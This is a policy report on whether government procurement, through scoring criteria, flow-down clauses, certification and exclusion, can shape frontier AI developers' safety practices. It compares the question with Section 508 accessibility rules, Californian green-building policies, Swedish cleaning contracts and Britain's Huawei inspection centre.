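# Government procurement rules and the safety practices of AI developers

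## How government buying can influence an AI developer

Government procurement is public bodies' purchase of goods and services, from school buses to software. The US federal government alone awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024). About $3.3 billion went to AI in 2022. Governments have long used this spending to pursue other goals as well, for instance by requiring suppliers to pay set wages or protect their computers against intruders.

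In the last few years, governments have also become customers of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies, for example, have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. A government that wants such a company to behave differently can pass a law or put a condition in a contract. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) groups procurement with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as mechanisms that steer companies through their finances. A developer can refuse the condition and lose the sale, so the government's influence depends largely on how much the developer wants the sale.

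### From solicitation to contract

An agency that wants a chatbot for its staff publishes a solicitation, often a "request for proposals", which describes the need and invites companies to bid. Officials score the bids, choose a winner, settle the price and duration, and sign a contract whose clauses bind the supplier for that period. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes this sequence in US cities, some of which also put every contract to a public meeting of the city council. Federal purchases follow the same broad order, but the contracting officer must also find the bidder "responsible", meaning fit and able to do the work, before awarding the contract.

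A safety condition can enter the scoring as what the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, calls a floor or a discriminator. A floor is pass or fail, so bidders get no credit for exceeding it. If an agency requires chatbots to run on a cloud service with a federal security authorization, it will reject any that don't, however good the model.

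A discriminator earns a bidder a better rating, but the agency does not require it. For example, an agency might give up to 10 of 100 points for evidence that outside experts tested the model for dangerous capabilities before its release. A developer that skipped the tests could still bid, but if it scored 82 points on everything else, it would lose to a rival that scored 76 and the full 10 for testing.

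Tillipman thinks a discriminator, which earns a bidder extra points, is often more powerful at first than a floor, which every bidder must meet. Suppliers adjust to the discriminator before anyone has announced a mandate, and agencies can turn it into a floor later. This effect depends on real competition between suppliers. If an agency wants several leading models and buys them all, developers have little reason to work for ten extra points.

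Not every purchase involves scoring. Johnson and colleagues interviewed nineteen employees of seven US cities and found that cities often acquire AI through small purchases on a government payment card, university partnerships, free public chatbots, and new features that vendors turn on in software the city already has. Their starting point was New Orleans, where the police used predictive software donated by the data-analysis company Palantir. Because the city paid nothing, its usual checks never began, and key council members did not know the arrangement existed. A safety condition in a model solicitation would have made no difference in that case.

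### Lists, exclusions and certificates

Before any agency writes a solicitation, an approved-vendor list can determine which suppliers or products public bodies may buy. In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with whom it has already negotiated prices and terms. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude joined it in August 2025, according to GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). Being listed makes a product easy to buy, but whether it makes the product safer depends on the conditions of entry.

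An exclusion is a law, order or designation that bars a named supplier or product from government use. The mildest form is the device ban, which keeps an app off government-owned phones and computers but leaves everyone else free to install it. Because an exclusion targets a company rather than a defect, the company may have nothing it can fix. Many exclusions, though not all, also give the company no way to regain eligibility.

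Under a certification regime, such as the US FedRAMP programme that authorizes cloud services for federal use, the government publishes a standard and a supplier must be assessed against it before it can sell to the government. The supplier at least knows what to change. Checking is the weak point because outside assessment is slow and expensive, so governments often settle for self-attestation, a signed statement by the supplier that it meets the requirement.

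### Which safety practices a rule covers

Frontier developers do several different things in the name of safety, and a purchasing rule can cover one while leaving the rest alone.

Security against theft mostly means protecting the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can use the model without the developer's monitoring or terms of service. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen. Developers limit use through contract terms that forbid certain purposes and technical filters that block them. They also report incidents to customers or governments.

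A cloud security certificate addresses only the first of these, and only in part, because it covers the systems that hold government data but need not cover the separate machines on which the developer trains its next model. A developer could also earn the certificate without ever testing whether its model can help someone make biological weapons.

A developer can meet the government's security requirements and still come into dispute with it over limits on use, as Anthropic did. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in June 2025 it received the highest cloud authorizations for unclassified work. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025)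 excluded the company in 2026 after a dispute over limits on how its model could be used. These were written limits that Anthropic could not technically enforce on the Pentagon's systems, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A large customer can easily negotiate such limits away, so buying power can weaken a safety practice as well as strengthen it.

### Direct revenue

The simplest way for a government to influence a developer is to offer or withhold money. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The government may spend less than the ceiling, or nothing. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement, so its maximum averaged about $100 million a year.

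By comparison, the company's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Multiplying each quarter by four gives a rough annual rate.

| Quarter | Revenue | Annualised | Whole ceiling ($200 million) as a share | One year's half ($100 million) as a share |
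|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17 billion | $68 billion | 0.3% | 0.15% |

In the later quarter, Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, so the entire two-year contract was worth about 26 hours of revenue. The sum was small for Google from the start, since its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024.

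The chatbot deals for US agencies were designed to bring in almost no revenue. Under OneGov, a GSA programme that pools the government's purchases, OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 a year in August 2025. GSA (2025) then announced Claude for all three branches of government, also for $1, and GSA (2025) announced Gemini at 47 cents per agency. Agencies cannot put pressure on a developer by threatening to withhold such small payments. The developers gained users and presumably a better chance at later government purchases. GSA reported that by September 2026 the AI agreements had widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion, or about $400 per employee. If GSA measured those savings against ordinary prices, they are a rough estimate of what the developers gave up.

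That introductory period is ending. GSA's new terms for ChatGPT charge agencies discounted rates for what they use, with no minimum order or spending commitment. FedScoop reported at the time that the Gemini and Claude deals were also due to expire and that nobody had yet announced renewals. Once agencies pay for use, they have spending they can withhold, though how much depends on how heavily their staff come to rely on the tools.

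Figures for what developers now earn from the public sector are scarce, and the best available for Anthropic come from its lawsuit over the exclusion. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. According to the court order, Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 if it lost all business with federal agencies and defence contractors, so most of the money at stake came from customers other than the Pentagon. Rao was asking a court for relief and had every reason to estimate high. Even so, a loss of just $2 billion would equal about 3% of Anthropic's annualised 2026 revenue, ten times the share represented by the whole Pentagon contract.

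### Flow-down and the False Claims Act

Many government users reach a model through another company's product. The Pentagon has used Claude since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A model may also be part of a cloud service, a contractor's application or the tool a consultant uses to write a report. In an arrangement called flow-down, the main contractor passes a contract's conditions on to its subcontractors and suppliers. The government sometimes requires this. Tillipman cites a 2026 US Department of Energy clause on political neutrality in AI that applies to subcontractors at every tier. A developer can therefore be subject to the government's terms without signing a government contract.

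Contractors also pass conditions down to their suppliers without being required to, largely to protect themselves from liability under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor that signs a false claim without checking it can be liable. Private whistleblowers, often employees, may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

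A contractor might certify, without checking, that its AI supplier reports security incidents, and then bill the government $10 million for the service. If the supplier did not report them and a court counted the whole price as the government's loss, the contractor would owe $30 million before penalties, probably far more than it could have earned on the sale. The false statement has to be material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The Department of Energy has therefore told its contracting officers to treat compliance with its AI principles as "material" to award and payment. A court doesn't have to accept that label, but it helps the government's case. Tillipman argues that a main contractor facing this risk will write incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data into its agreements with the model's developer.

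The threat of punishment under the Act does not ensure that companies comply. The Pentagon's early cybersecurity rules relied on contractors to attest to their own compliance, while the Act was in force. Schoemaker recounts that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found many of the required controls missing, including some of the most basic. The Act punishes false statements, but a company can be careless for years before anyone checks its systems against its statement. A vague promise, such as one to develop AI "responsibly", is also hard to prove false.

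Flow-down, in which a contractor passes the government's conditions on to its suppliers, also has a gap specific to AI. A contractor that downloads an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy, may have no agreement with the developer that could include those conditions. If a contractor depends on one of the few leading closed models, the developer may have enough bargaining power to refuse them.

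### The signal to private buyers

A bank or a hospital can rarely judge for itself how well an AI developer protects its model weights, but it can easily rely on a government's assessment instead. Tillipman expects that a record of government testing will also influence federal agencies, even where no solicitation requires it, because few of them can assess a frontier model from scratch. Conversely, excluding a developer from government contracts can make private customers wary of a supplier they had been content with.

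Anthropic's case offers evidence on both sides. According to the court order, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in doubt or alarm after the government moved against it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its public share offering that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or demand extra contractual protection. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes similar warnings about commercial partners. However, companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, and customers who express concern do not necessarily cancel their orders. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold over the year in which this happened. That growth does not prove the government's signal was harmless, because a preliminary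 injunction limited the immediate effects of the exclusion from late March, and sales might have grown even faster without the exclusion.

A government purchasing rule can also affect private customers, even if they ignore it. Schoemaker observes that companies that build a process to satisfy the government often extend it to their commercial business. This effect, called a spillover, is most likely where making one product for all customers costs less than making two. Security controls around a single set of model weights are therefore more likely to spill over than a contract term about military use, because a developer can write one usage policy for the Pentagon and another for the public, as Anthropic did.

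Revenue, flow-down and signal all have less influence on a developer with little interest in government customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about procurement in general, noting that some frontier developers do not sell to government agencies and that it is uncertain whether insurers, investors and business customers would make up for the missing demand.

### Four questions for each case

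A company that loses a contract and later improves its security may have done so for other reasons. If a company changes nothing, it may be because there was nothing it could usefully change. Four questions help tell such cases apart.

1. What did the government ask the supplier to do? The request may be a published list of controls, a single contract term, or nothing beyond going away.
2. Could the supplier comply? A company can encrypt its files or hire an assessor. It cannot change the country in which its founders set it up.
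3. What did the supplier change? A new practice counts for more than a new document, and for more again if it extends to private customers.
4. Who bore the cost, and who gained? Small suppliers may pay more in proportion for the same certificate, and rivals pick up the sales that an excluded company loses. Where a government uses a security or safety rule to shield domestic or established suppliers from competition, the result is protectionist capture, and it can occur even when the security concern is real.

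## Accessible software and green buildings: purchasing rules that reached private markets

The US government has required accessible technology in its own purchases for about 25 years. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress amended in 1998, covers software, websites, electronic documents and equipment such as copiers. Agencies must give employees and members of the public with disabilities access comparable to everyone else's, unless that would impose an undue burden. The law does not bind companies that sell only to private customers, but Tillipman credits it with reshaping the commercial market, and she thinks government testing of frontier models could spread the same way.

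### What suppliers have to do

A blind employee may use a screen reader, a program that reads the text on the screen aloud. The program works only if the software's buttons have labels in the code and its images have written descriptions. The Access Board, the federal agency that writes the Section 508 standards, published the first set in December 2000. Its 2017 revision adopted the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which an international community of web programmers had already developed. The guidelines include testable criteria, such as a minimum contrast between text and background.

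A supplier can meet such criteria with ordinary engineering work, and may still win the contract if that work is incomplete. When no product on the market meets every standard, the agency must buy the one that meets them best, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Subpart A General Section by Section Analysis*. The rule therefore often ranks competing products rather than setting a minimum they must all meet. Agencies use this exception often. In fiscal 2025, just eight of them reported 979 such authorizations in force.

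A 2021 procurement notice in the Federal Register confirmed that Section 508 also applies to commercial off-the-shelf products and to small purchases. An agency often buys the same word processor as a law firm. If the supplier makes it accessible for the agency, the law firm gets the accessible version too, unless the supplier maintains two versions.

The cost of accessibility appears to be modest. The U.S. Access Board's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2017) put it at about $534 million a year for purchased technology, roughly 1.1% of the $46.5 billion that agencies spent on such products. Agencies pay part of this through higher prices and suppliers pay part through lower profits, but the split is unknown. The estimate is rough because the Board's consultants lacked data from contractors and assumed that accessibility took up the same share of contractors' costs as it did in the agencies'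 own work.

### How the paperwork spread

Suppliers document their compliance on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, or VPAT. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include major hardware and software companies, created it with GSA in 2001, according to Level Access' *Navigating VPAT 2* (2022). The supplier itself attests to how far its product meets each part of the standard, and the completed form is called an "accessibility conformance report".

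Other buyers soon had reasons to want the same form. Some states passed laws modelled on Section 508, and Missouri's covers public colleges and universities, according to GSA. Pittsburg State University, in Kansas, requires a VPAT or a conformance report before it buys software, renews it or accepts it as a donation. A similar rule might have applied to the predictive software that Palantir donated to New Orleans. Kent State University tells suppliers on its *Voluntary Product Assessment Template (VPAT)* page that a thorough form can speed up a purchase. Some private companies' purchasing departments have also adopted the form, according to Microassist's *Introducing VPAT 2.0*, though Microassist is a vendor in this field.

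Tillipman argues that the federal baseline became the market baseline, and that suppliers found one accessible product cheaper than separate federal and commercial lines. This is plausible, but it is stated more confidently than the evidence supports. Many of the buyers who ask for a VPAT are public bodies with legal duties of their own. The Access Board observed in 2017 that states and public universities had typically drawn on Section 508, whereas US corporations had used WCAG. The federal government eventually moved to the technical standard that private companies were already using. The Board forecast that this change would help manufacturers sell "a single line of accessible products" to public and private customers, but nobody has measured how much of the accessibility in commercial software is due to Section 508.

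### What official reviews found

Federal agencies still buy and publish a great deal that does not meet the standards. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, which draws on answers from 60 agencies and their components, gives an average conformance score of 1.96 out of 5. Of the most-viewed public web pages, 37% fully conformed. Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment* puts the figure a year earlier at 23%, but GSA warns against treating the rise as progress because fewer agencies responded and the questions changed.

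Software is a better measure of suppliers than web pages, since agencies write many of their web pages in-house. Agencies had tested only about 5% of the roughly 47,000 software products they owned or operated, and 47% of those tested fully conformed.

The reason seems to be that agencies ask for accessibility more often than they check for it. Forty-eight percent almost always include the requirements in their solicitations, but only 30% almost always verify what the supplier delivers, and about a quarter rarely or never do. Agencies with better purchasing procedures did not have meaningfully better conformance. Agencies also told GSA that suppliers' conformance reports were inconsistent or unreliable. The Justice Department went more than a decade without issuing the compliance report that Congress required, according to Government Executive (2025).

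States had the same trouble. GCN (2015) reported that most of them tried to hold suppliers to standards such as Section 508 "with marginal success". NASCIO's *Accessibility and Procurement 101* (2025), written for the states' chief information officers, still advised states to build the federal standards into their purchasing policies. The form had become much more common than the practice it was supposed to document.

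### Green buildings in California

Section 508 applied to every federal agency at once, so there is no similar group without the rule for comparison. City governments are easier to study because only some adopt a purchasing rule. Simcoe and Toffel (2014, *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*) used this variation to measure whether rules for public buildings also changed private buildings.

The rules concerned LEED, a rating scheme that the nonprofit US Green Building Council started in 1998. A building earns points for features such as water efficiency and can qualify as certified, silver, gold or platinum. Simcoe and Toffel collected data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008 and looked for policies that required green construction only for the city's own buildings. They excluded seven cities whose policies also bound private developers.

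Cities that adopt such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore sorted cities into cells by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a stand-in for environmental taste. They dropped any cell without both adopters and non-adopters, then weighted the remaining cities so that both groups were spread across the cells in the same proportions. In a cell with two adopters and ten non-adopters, for example, each non-adopter counts as a fifth of a city. This left 26 adopters and 180 comparison cities, and the two groups were also similar in income, education and number of solar installations.

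They then estimated

*Y* = α + β × *exposure* + γ*X* + ε

where *Y* is the number of private buildings registered for LEED in a city by 2008, *exposure* is the number of years since the city adopted its policy, and *X* stands for controls such as income and new construction. The estimate of β was 2.1. A city with a three-year-old policy would thus have about six more private registrations than a similar city without one, against an average total of 7.4. Registration only declares an intention to certify. The researchers used it because certification came two to three years later, and they had anecdotal evidence that few registered buildings failed.

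Local expertise grew too. Architects, contractors and other professionals can become LEED accredited by passing an exam, and adopting cities gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than the cities they were matched with, or 22% of the average total. This result was significant only at the 10% level.

The policies added about 0.56 government registrations a year, so there were almost four extra private buildings for every extra public one. That ratio is surprisingly high, and adopting cities may have differed in some way the matching missed, perhaps by giving green projects faster permits. To test this, Simcoe and Toffel looked at 80 cities that had no policy but bordered one that did. Private registrations there were also about 12% higher than in matched cities, which faster permits in the neighbouring city cannot explain.

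Other checks gave the findings less support. When the researchers compared trends before and after each policy, the increase was no longer statistically significant in adopting cities, though it was still significant in neighbouring ones. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to seek accreditation at a faster rate before the policies took effect, perhaps because of public debate about a coming policy or because green building was spreading in the region regardless.

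If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that city purchasing broke a deadlock between developers and the building trades. Architects have little reason to study for the LEED exam if nobody is ordering LEED buildings, and developers hesitate to order them if few local architects can design them. A city that commits to green buildings gives architects a reason to study. Simcoe and Toffel did not test this explanation directly, but they found evidence against two alternatives. The effect was not concentrated in greener cities, as it should have been if the rules worked by raising public awareness, or in small cities, as it should have been if they worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices.

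The study also cautions against applying its result elsewhere, because government accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, LEED was just emerging as the dominant standard, and certified buildings commanded rents three to five percent higher. It did not measure whether the extra certified buildings saved any energy.

### A rule with little effect in Sweden

In *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy*, Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues (2015) studied 337 purchases of cleaning services by Swedish public authorities in 2009 and 2010. The authorities set 28 different environmental criteria on matters such as chemicals, vehicles and management systems. If those criteria had forced firms to change, some firms should have chosen not to bid to avoid the expense. The researchers found at best a weak effect on which firms bid and how many, whether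 the firms were large or small.

*Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control*, from the Swedish research institute SNS, argues that the environmental requirements were too low to affect potential suppliers. *Market response to environmental policy via public procurement* (Drake, Lundberg and Lundberg, 2024) compared two periods of Swedish regulation, the later one with more explicit green ambitions, and also found little sign that the criteria influenced bids in the way an effective policy would require. Neither study measured sales to private customers, but a cleaning company that doesn't change its practices for government contracts has no new practice to extend to private ones.

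### When a rule reaches private customers

Three conditions seem to matter. The first is a public standard that other buyers can copy and that requires more than suppliers already do. WCAG and LEED are public. The Swedish criteria were too, but they apparently required too little.

The second is that suppliers would find it costly to serve government and private customers separately. A software supplier would have to maintain two versions. But a developer designs each building anew and could easily make only the public ones green. In California, the carryover came from the architects' training, which they had already paid for and could use on any project.

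The third is other buyers who want the same feature. State universities needed accessible software to comply with accessibility laws, and landlords could charge more rent for green offices.

The government's share of the market also matters. The small size of Anthropic's Pentagon contract suggests that this share is much smaller for AI developers than for builders, so a procurement rule for AI would have to rely on the other conditions. Those conditions hold to different degrees for different safety practices.

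**Dangerous-capability testing.** Once a developer has tested a model, the result is relevant to everyone who uses it, so making a separate version for private buyers would save the developer nothing. The exception is a government version with extra training or weaker safeguards, which would need its own tests. But the standard may not be public. The benchmark that the US government ordered in June 2026 to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities is classified, as Tillipman points out. A bank could ask whether a developer had taken part but could not see what the test required. Demand from private buyers is also doubtful, because the tests mostly protect other people. A hospital that wants a chatbot to draft letters has little reason to pay more for a model that was tested for whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

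**Model-weight security.** Developers sell separate government versions of their models that run on authorized cloud services. A rule that covers only those services can leave the commercial copies of the weights as exposed as before, and a thief needs only one copy. If the rule covered the weights wherever the developer keeps them, including on its training machines, the developer could not offer private customers a cheaper, less protected version. Even the narrower rule might help protect commercial copies, since engineers who learn to protect the government's copy can use the same skills on the others, much as the Californian architects did. Private customers mostly care about their own data, but the developer has its own commercial reason to prevent theft of its model.

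**Use restrictions** are the least likely to spread to private markets, because a developer can give the government its own usage policy, as Anthropic did, and can set many technical filters differently for each customer. Buyers also disagree about which limits they want, and many would prefer fewer limits on their own use.

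## Huawei: supervised access in Britain, then exclusion

A government that distrusts a supplier can inspect its products or exclude them. Britain inspected equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for ten years before ordering its removal from the country's newest mobile networks. The United States relied on exclusion and never set up a comparable inspection system.

Ren Zhengfei, a former officer in the Chinese army, founded Huawei in 1987, and it became one of the world's largest makers of telephone-network equipment. Western officials feared that the Chinese state could use that equipment to intercept traffic or shut networks down. In Britain, most buyers were private operators such as BT, so the government had to influence their purchases rather than its own, and it was slow to start. BT told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in a large contract, and signed one with the company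 in 2005, but officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013).

### The evaluation centre in Banbury

In 2010 the British government persuaded Huawei to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the whole centre and employed its staff, who numbered 22 in early 2013 and 39 at the end of 2020. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored the clearances and approved the list of products for HCSEC to examine.

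The parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the evaluation centre's staff. The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, argued against this in the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He said that only Huawei employees could count on full access to the company's code and engineers, because its confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would restrict outsiders. He recommended instead that GCHQ lead senior appointments and that a new board oversee the centre.

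The Oversight Board began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, the centre, government departments and telephone operators. Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns. All the board's members, including Huawei's, agreed on the reports of 2018 to 2021, so it is hard to dismiss their criticism as the work of a hostile government.

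Huawei had a commercial reason to accept all this, because approval in Britain could help it win over other governments. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky later opened similar code-review centres. Using the centre in Britain was voluntary for operators, and in 2013 only three of the five that bought Huawei equipment did so.

### Matching the inspected code to the code in use

Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler turns into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Binaries are much harder to read, so inspectors want the source code. But reading it reveals little about a phone mast if Huawei built the mast's software from different code.

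In principle, the inspectors have a simple way to check that they have read the right code. They compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary that Huawei ships. A match, which the Board called "binary equivalence", does not rule out flaws in the code.

In practice it took most of a decade. The centre's first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei sent the full code by the end of 2017, ahead of schedule. But the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) found that Huawei's own build process still could not reliably produce the same binary twice. Some of the computers that compiled the software held leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of the tools gave different results depending on a machine's settings.

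By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. Each match still required a special project for Britain, but the NCSC wanted matches to be a routine result of how Huawei made software.

An evaluator who tests an AI model faces the same problem. If the developer retrains the model or changes its safeguards after the test, the result is of limited use unless the evaluator can confirm which version customers are using.

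### What the inspectors found

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre's work had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. From 2018 it offered only "limited assurance". The inspectors still could not trace the code they inspected to the equipment in use, and they had found that many circuit boards ran an old operating system whose maker would end normal support in 2020.

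The most detailed findings are in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station; the later one was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. It looked, for example, at OpenSSL, a free software library for encrypting traffic. A careful manufacturer keeps one current copy, so one update fixes a flaw everywhere. The earlier version of Huawei's software had 70 complete copies of four different OpenSSL releases, plus 304 partial copies. The later version had 6 complete and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

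The inspectors also checked how the software copied data. If a program copies more data than the reserved memory can hold, the excess can overwrite other memory and let an attacker take control. Huawei's own rules therefore required functions that check the size first. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, about 11% of calls to copy memory and 22% of calls to copy text used unsafe functions. In some places programmers had redefined a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one. The NCSC concluded that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

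These defects were basic engineering mistakes that many kinds of attacker could exploit. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) called "extraordinary action" to limit the risk. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but its fix added a command that could switch off other layers of protection.

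### What Huawei fixed

The last published report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), covers 2020. The account below draws on it and the earlier reports.

| Problem | Earlier finding | Position at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching inspected code to code in use | Failed in 2011; one product matched by early 2018 | Eight builds matched, with a commitment to cover all official releases of network products sold in Britain |
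| Outdated operating system | No credible plan in 2018 | 52% of affected circuit boards fixed or replaced, 23% past their supported life, 25% still to do |
| Critical flaws in broadband equipment | Discovered in 2019 | All fixed, and some of the code rewritten |
| Other flaws the centre reported | Some persisted in newer versions in 2018 | Huawei fixed all those reported during the year |
| General quality of the engineering | "Serious and systematic defects" | "No overall improvement" during 2020 |

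Huawei usually complied with specific requests. It had much more trouble changing how it developed software, which would have prevented similar flaws. British officials first demanded in 2010 that it properly control how it tracked and assembled its code. When the centre documented continuing failures in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings, and two years later the centre found the same problems across its product lines.

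Huawei accepted the criticism in late 2018 and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming its software engineering. The NCSC regarded this as only an initial budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify, and a year later it still had not seen a credible plan. The sum was also small for Huawei. At $400 million a year, it was less than 2% of the company's 2021 research and development spending, which MyJoyOnline's *Huawei releases 2021 annual report* gives as CNY142.7 billion, or about $22 billion.

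Still, the programme was only in its second year when Britain decided to remove Huawei's equipment, and the NCSC's technical director had thought it would take five years at best. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) cited Ren's open letter explaining the programme to all employees and quoted the NCSC's view that the defects did not come from state interference.

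There is little sign that the improvements reached customers elsewhere. Britain's four mobile operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base-station software in 2019, and the Board had no evidence for Huawei's claim that they were part of a global product line. The NCSC suspected that the company was making isolated fixes to the products it sold in Britain. Unlike the suppliers of accessible software, Huawei was already maintaining several versions, so it could improve the British ones alone.

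The supervision also lacked a clear penalty, because a worse grade from the Board did not automatically reduce Huawei's sales. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government still allowed the company to supply up to 35% of the 5G access network, the part that connects phones to masts. It excluded Huawei only from the core, which routes the traffic, and from other sensitive parts.

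### Section 889: the American exclusion

The US Congress took a different approach in August 2018. Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019 names five Chinese companies: the network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. It contains two main bans.

The ban on buying took effect in August 2019. A federal agency may not buy equipment or services in which the named companies' products are a substantial or essential component. For instance, an agency may not buy an office phone system built around a Huawei switch, even from an American reseller.

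The ban on contracting took effect a year later and covers what the contractor itself uses. If a consulting firm runs its Singapore office on Huawei routers, a US agency may not hire it to redesign tax forms, even though the routers have nothing to do with the work. The ban has exceptions, such as for equipment that cannot redirect or read users' traffic, and agencies can grant temporary waivers.

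Bidders do much of the enforcement themselves. They must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they use and attest to the result, and a false statement can expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. Contractors must extend the ban on buying to their subcontractors, but not the ban on contracting.

Section 889 therefore affects private markets much more forcefully than the accessibility rules do, because any company that wants federal contracts has to change its own purchases.

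Under the law, Huawei could not regain its eligibility by meeting any standard of code quality or openness. Huawei sued in 2019, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020.

### Why Britain changed course

On 14 July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year, and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), gave US sanctions as the reason, not the defects the Banbury engineers had found.

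The US had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so companies needed a licence to send it American goods and technology. Huawei began replacing American components. The NCSC examined the modified products and still thought it could manage the risk. The January 2020 decision to let Huawei stay took this assessment into account.

In May 2020 Washington extended its controls to many chips made outside the US with American technology. In a blog post quoted in 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report*, Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, explained that factories using American technology could not make chips for Huawei, even if Huawei had a finished design. Almost all advanced factories used American technology.

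The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain with parts that British inspectors could not vouch for. A shortage of equipment was a lesser worry because Huawei had offered to set aside enough stock to cover two British operators for five years, according to *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*.

The technical argument is plausible. According to the NCSC's part of the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report, the centre began analysing Huawei's modified products in late 2019, and early results suggested that it would have to do more work on hardware, which might limit how many products it could check. Political pressure may also have contributed, as Washington had lobbied hard for a British ban and some Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled against the January decision. But the sequence of events makes it unlikely that Britain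 would have ordered full removal in July 2020 without the new export controls.

The order became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). Operators had to remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security by January 2023 and from the network core by the end of that year (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK*). The core deadline had originally been January 2023, but BT had warned that it might miss that date because of the pandemic (Fierce Network, *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*).

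As of December 2026, operators have about a year left to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. Huawei will still be present in Britain after that, because the removal order does not cover full-fibre broadband. For those networks, the government limited Huawei's share and restricted new installations, partly to avoid leaving operators with a single supplier.

### Who paid and who gained

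The British government expected its restrictions, including the January 2020 limits, to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years, according to Advanced Television's *Huawei 5G tech must be stripped from UK by 2027* (2020). Operators had to pay for the work and presumably passed some of the cost on to customers.

In the US the burden fell mainly on small rural carriers, which had bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap. The largest carriers had mostly avoided it. Section 889 did not itself require carriers to remove anything. A separate 2020 law set up a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) programme to reimburse smaller carriers for replacing the equipment.

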